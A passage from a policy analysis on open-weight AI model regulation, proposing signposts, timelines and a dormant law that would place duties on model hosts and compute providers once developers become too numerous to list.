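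Adding duties for intermediaries is therefore a better plan than transferring developers' duties to them. The new duties can start with cases that developer rules have never covered, such as modified copies, and expand if the assumption about developers starts to fail.

### Four signposts

A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to falsify, according to Dewar and colleagues. None of those available for AI fully meets this standard.

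| Signpost | Data source | Latest value | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct developers above a compute threshold | Epoch AI's database, state registers | 12 above 10^25 FLOP | More than 100 |
| Lag of open models behind closed ones | Benchmarks and government tests | 4 months in general, 6–7 months in cyber | Shorter than the time needed to start new duties |
| Share of widely used models from unlisted developers | Downloads from hosts, use of inference services | No regular official figure | More than a quarter |
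| Share of serious incidents traced to those models | Incident reports, police and security firms | No regular official figure | More than a quarter |

Counting developers depends on uncertain estimates. When Epoch AI has to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, it is typically off by a factor of 2.2. It identified another 22 models that might be above the threshold, and its list includes no models released after mid-2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the seven developers with the highest scores in its capabilities index, have no model among the 33. State registers would be more official, but they leave out developers with too little revenue.

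The open-weight lag depends on what the tests measure, and the four-month average in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* covers only general capabilities. The lag mainly shows how much time a government has to respond once a dangerous ability appears, and a short lag doesn't mean that developers can't be identified.

Usage would be a better guide to which developers matter, but download counts measure it poorly. A company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated system may download another a thousand times for testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that developers of open models may not know how people use them and suggests other ways to monitor the market. Large hosts and inference services could report monthly usage totals for their most popular models without naming customers.

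Incident figures are more seriously biased, because under the California and New York laws large developers report their own incidents. A count of those reports would include almost none from unlisted developers, however many there were. Investigators would have to trace incidents independently, and victims seldom know which model an attacker used. The number of traced incidents would also be small. If three of ten involved unlisted developers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 65%. A regulator should review its plan after a single very serious incident, without waiting for a percentage.

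### How long new duties take

Past measures show how long a government might need after it notices a problem.

| Measure | Counted from | Time until it applied or will apply |
|---|---|---|
| US order on Claude Fable 5 | Directive to Anthropic | Immediate |
| US remote access rule | Publication | Immediate for new sales, 90 days for existing data centres |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Parliament's proposal | About 9 months |
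| US DNA screening policy | White House announcement | About 11 months |
| California's AB 853, duty on model hosts | Enactment in October 2025 | Nearly 15 months |
| US customer checks by cloud companies | Executive order in January 2021 | No final rule after almost 6 years |

The two fastest measures relied on export powers the government already had or claimed to have. AB 853 is the closest example of a new duty on hosts. A law about dangerous abilities might take even longer, because they are harder to check for than AB 853's markers.

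Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous new ability and a legislature passes a law on the same day. If open models lag by four months, one has the ability in month four. If the law takes as long to come into force as AB 853, hosts need not act until month 15, which leaves 11 months of unrestricted downloads. With the longer lag for cyber capabilities, the gap is eight or nine months. In practice the gap would be longer, because legislatures also need time to write and debate the law.

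Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners estimate how much warning they will get and how long an action takes, and consider starting now if the action takes longer than the warning lasts. Here the action takes fifteen months and the warning lasts four, so a government that wants hosts to be ready can't wait for the signpost.

### What to prepare in advance

A legislature could pass a law now whose main duties stay inactive until a regulator finds, with published reasons, that developers have become too many to list. The law would specify which companies must act, what they must do and how they can appeal. The duties could lapse six months after activation unless the regulator renewed them, so that a mistaken finding didn't impose them permanently.

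If testers need six weeks to confirm a dangerous ability and companies get 90 days to comply, the duty starts after about four and a half months, which is slightly too late if the lag is four months. The largest hosts would therefore need a much shorter deadline, perhaps two weeks, which they could meet only if the systems were already in place.

Some preparations have to operate from the beginning:

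- Compute providers keep records of their large customers, because nobody can recreate missing records after an incident.
- Hosts and inference services report which models people use most, so that the regulator can read its signposts.
- The regulator and the largest hosts agree on a secure way to share hashes of banned files, and test it every year.
- Government testers develop and update their tests before they need them.

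The government should also keep trying to make the original assumption true. Checks on large compute customers would help it find new developers, and it could offer foreign developers of open models early testing in return for naming a contact. These are shaping actions, and Dewar and colleagues warn that a clumsy hedge can undermine them. Their example is a person facing a wild animal, who should stand still and look fierce because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Similarly, if a government announced that hosts would soon take over, developers could cite that to argue for weaker duties of their own. The law should therefore state that activation leaves developers' duties unchanged.

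The US Congress might be able to pass such a law in 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, and Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Congress could add inactive duties for hosts and compute providers to the same bill, although Trahan's Republican co-author hadn't agreed to her existing changes by December.

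### The cost of acting too early

Full duties that start too soon do harm even if no emergency follows. Small hosts may close, researchers may lose access to harmless models, and companies may spend years complying with checks designed for the wrong danger. Early duties could also send users to unregulated hosts before an emergency, so regulated hosts would handle fewer downloads when it came.

An example with invented costs shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an open model gains an ability that hosts should block. Full duties cost $100 million a year, and an inactive law $5 million. The gap is the 11 months calculated above if nothing is prepared, but an inactive law with a 90-day deadline cuts it to half a month. The table shows the expected annual cost, including the harm that full duties would have prevented.

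| Policy | Gap | If each month of the gap causes $50 million of harm | If each month causes $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and legislate later | 11 months | $55 million | $2.75 billion |
| Inactive law | Half a month | $7.5 million | $130 million |
| Full duties now | None | $100 million | $100 million |

The inactive law is the cheapest option if each month of the gap causes between about $4.8 million and $1.9 billion of preventable harm. Waiting is cheaper if the harm is below that range, and full duties are cheaper if it is above. The calculation understates the cost of delay because files downloaded during the gap stay in circulation after it closes.

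A large cyberattack or an engineered pandemic could easily exceed the upper figure. This supports permanent testing of the few most capable open models before hosts distribute them, even while the list of developers is short. Testing millions of ordinary files as well would add greatly to the cost without preventing much of that harm. Duties on hosts to deal with sexual deepfakes don't need to wait for a signpost, because the harm is already happening and hosts can recognise many of the models from their labels.
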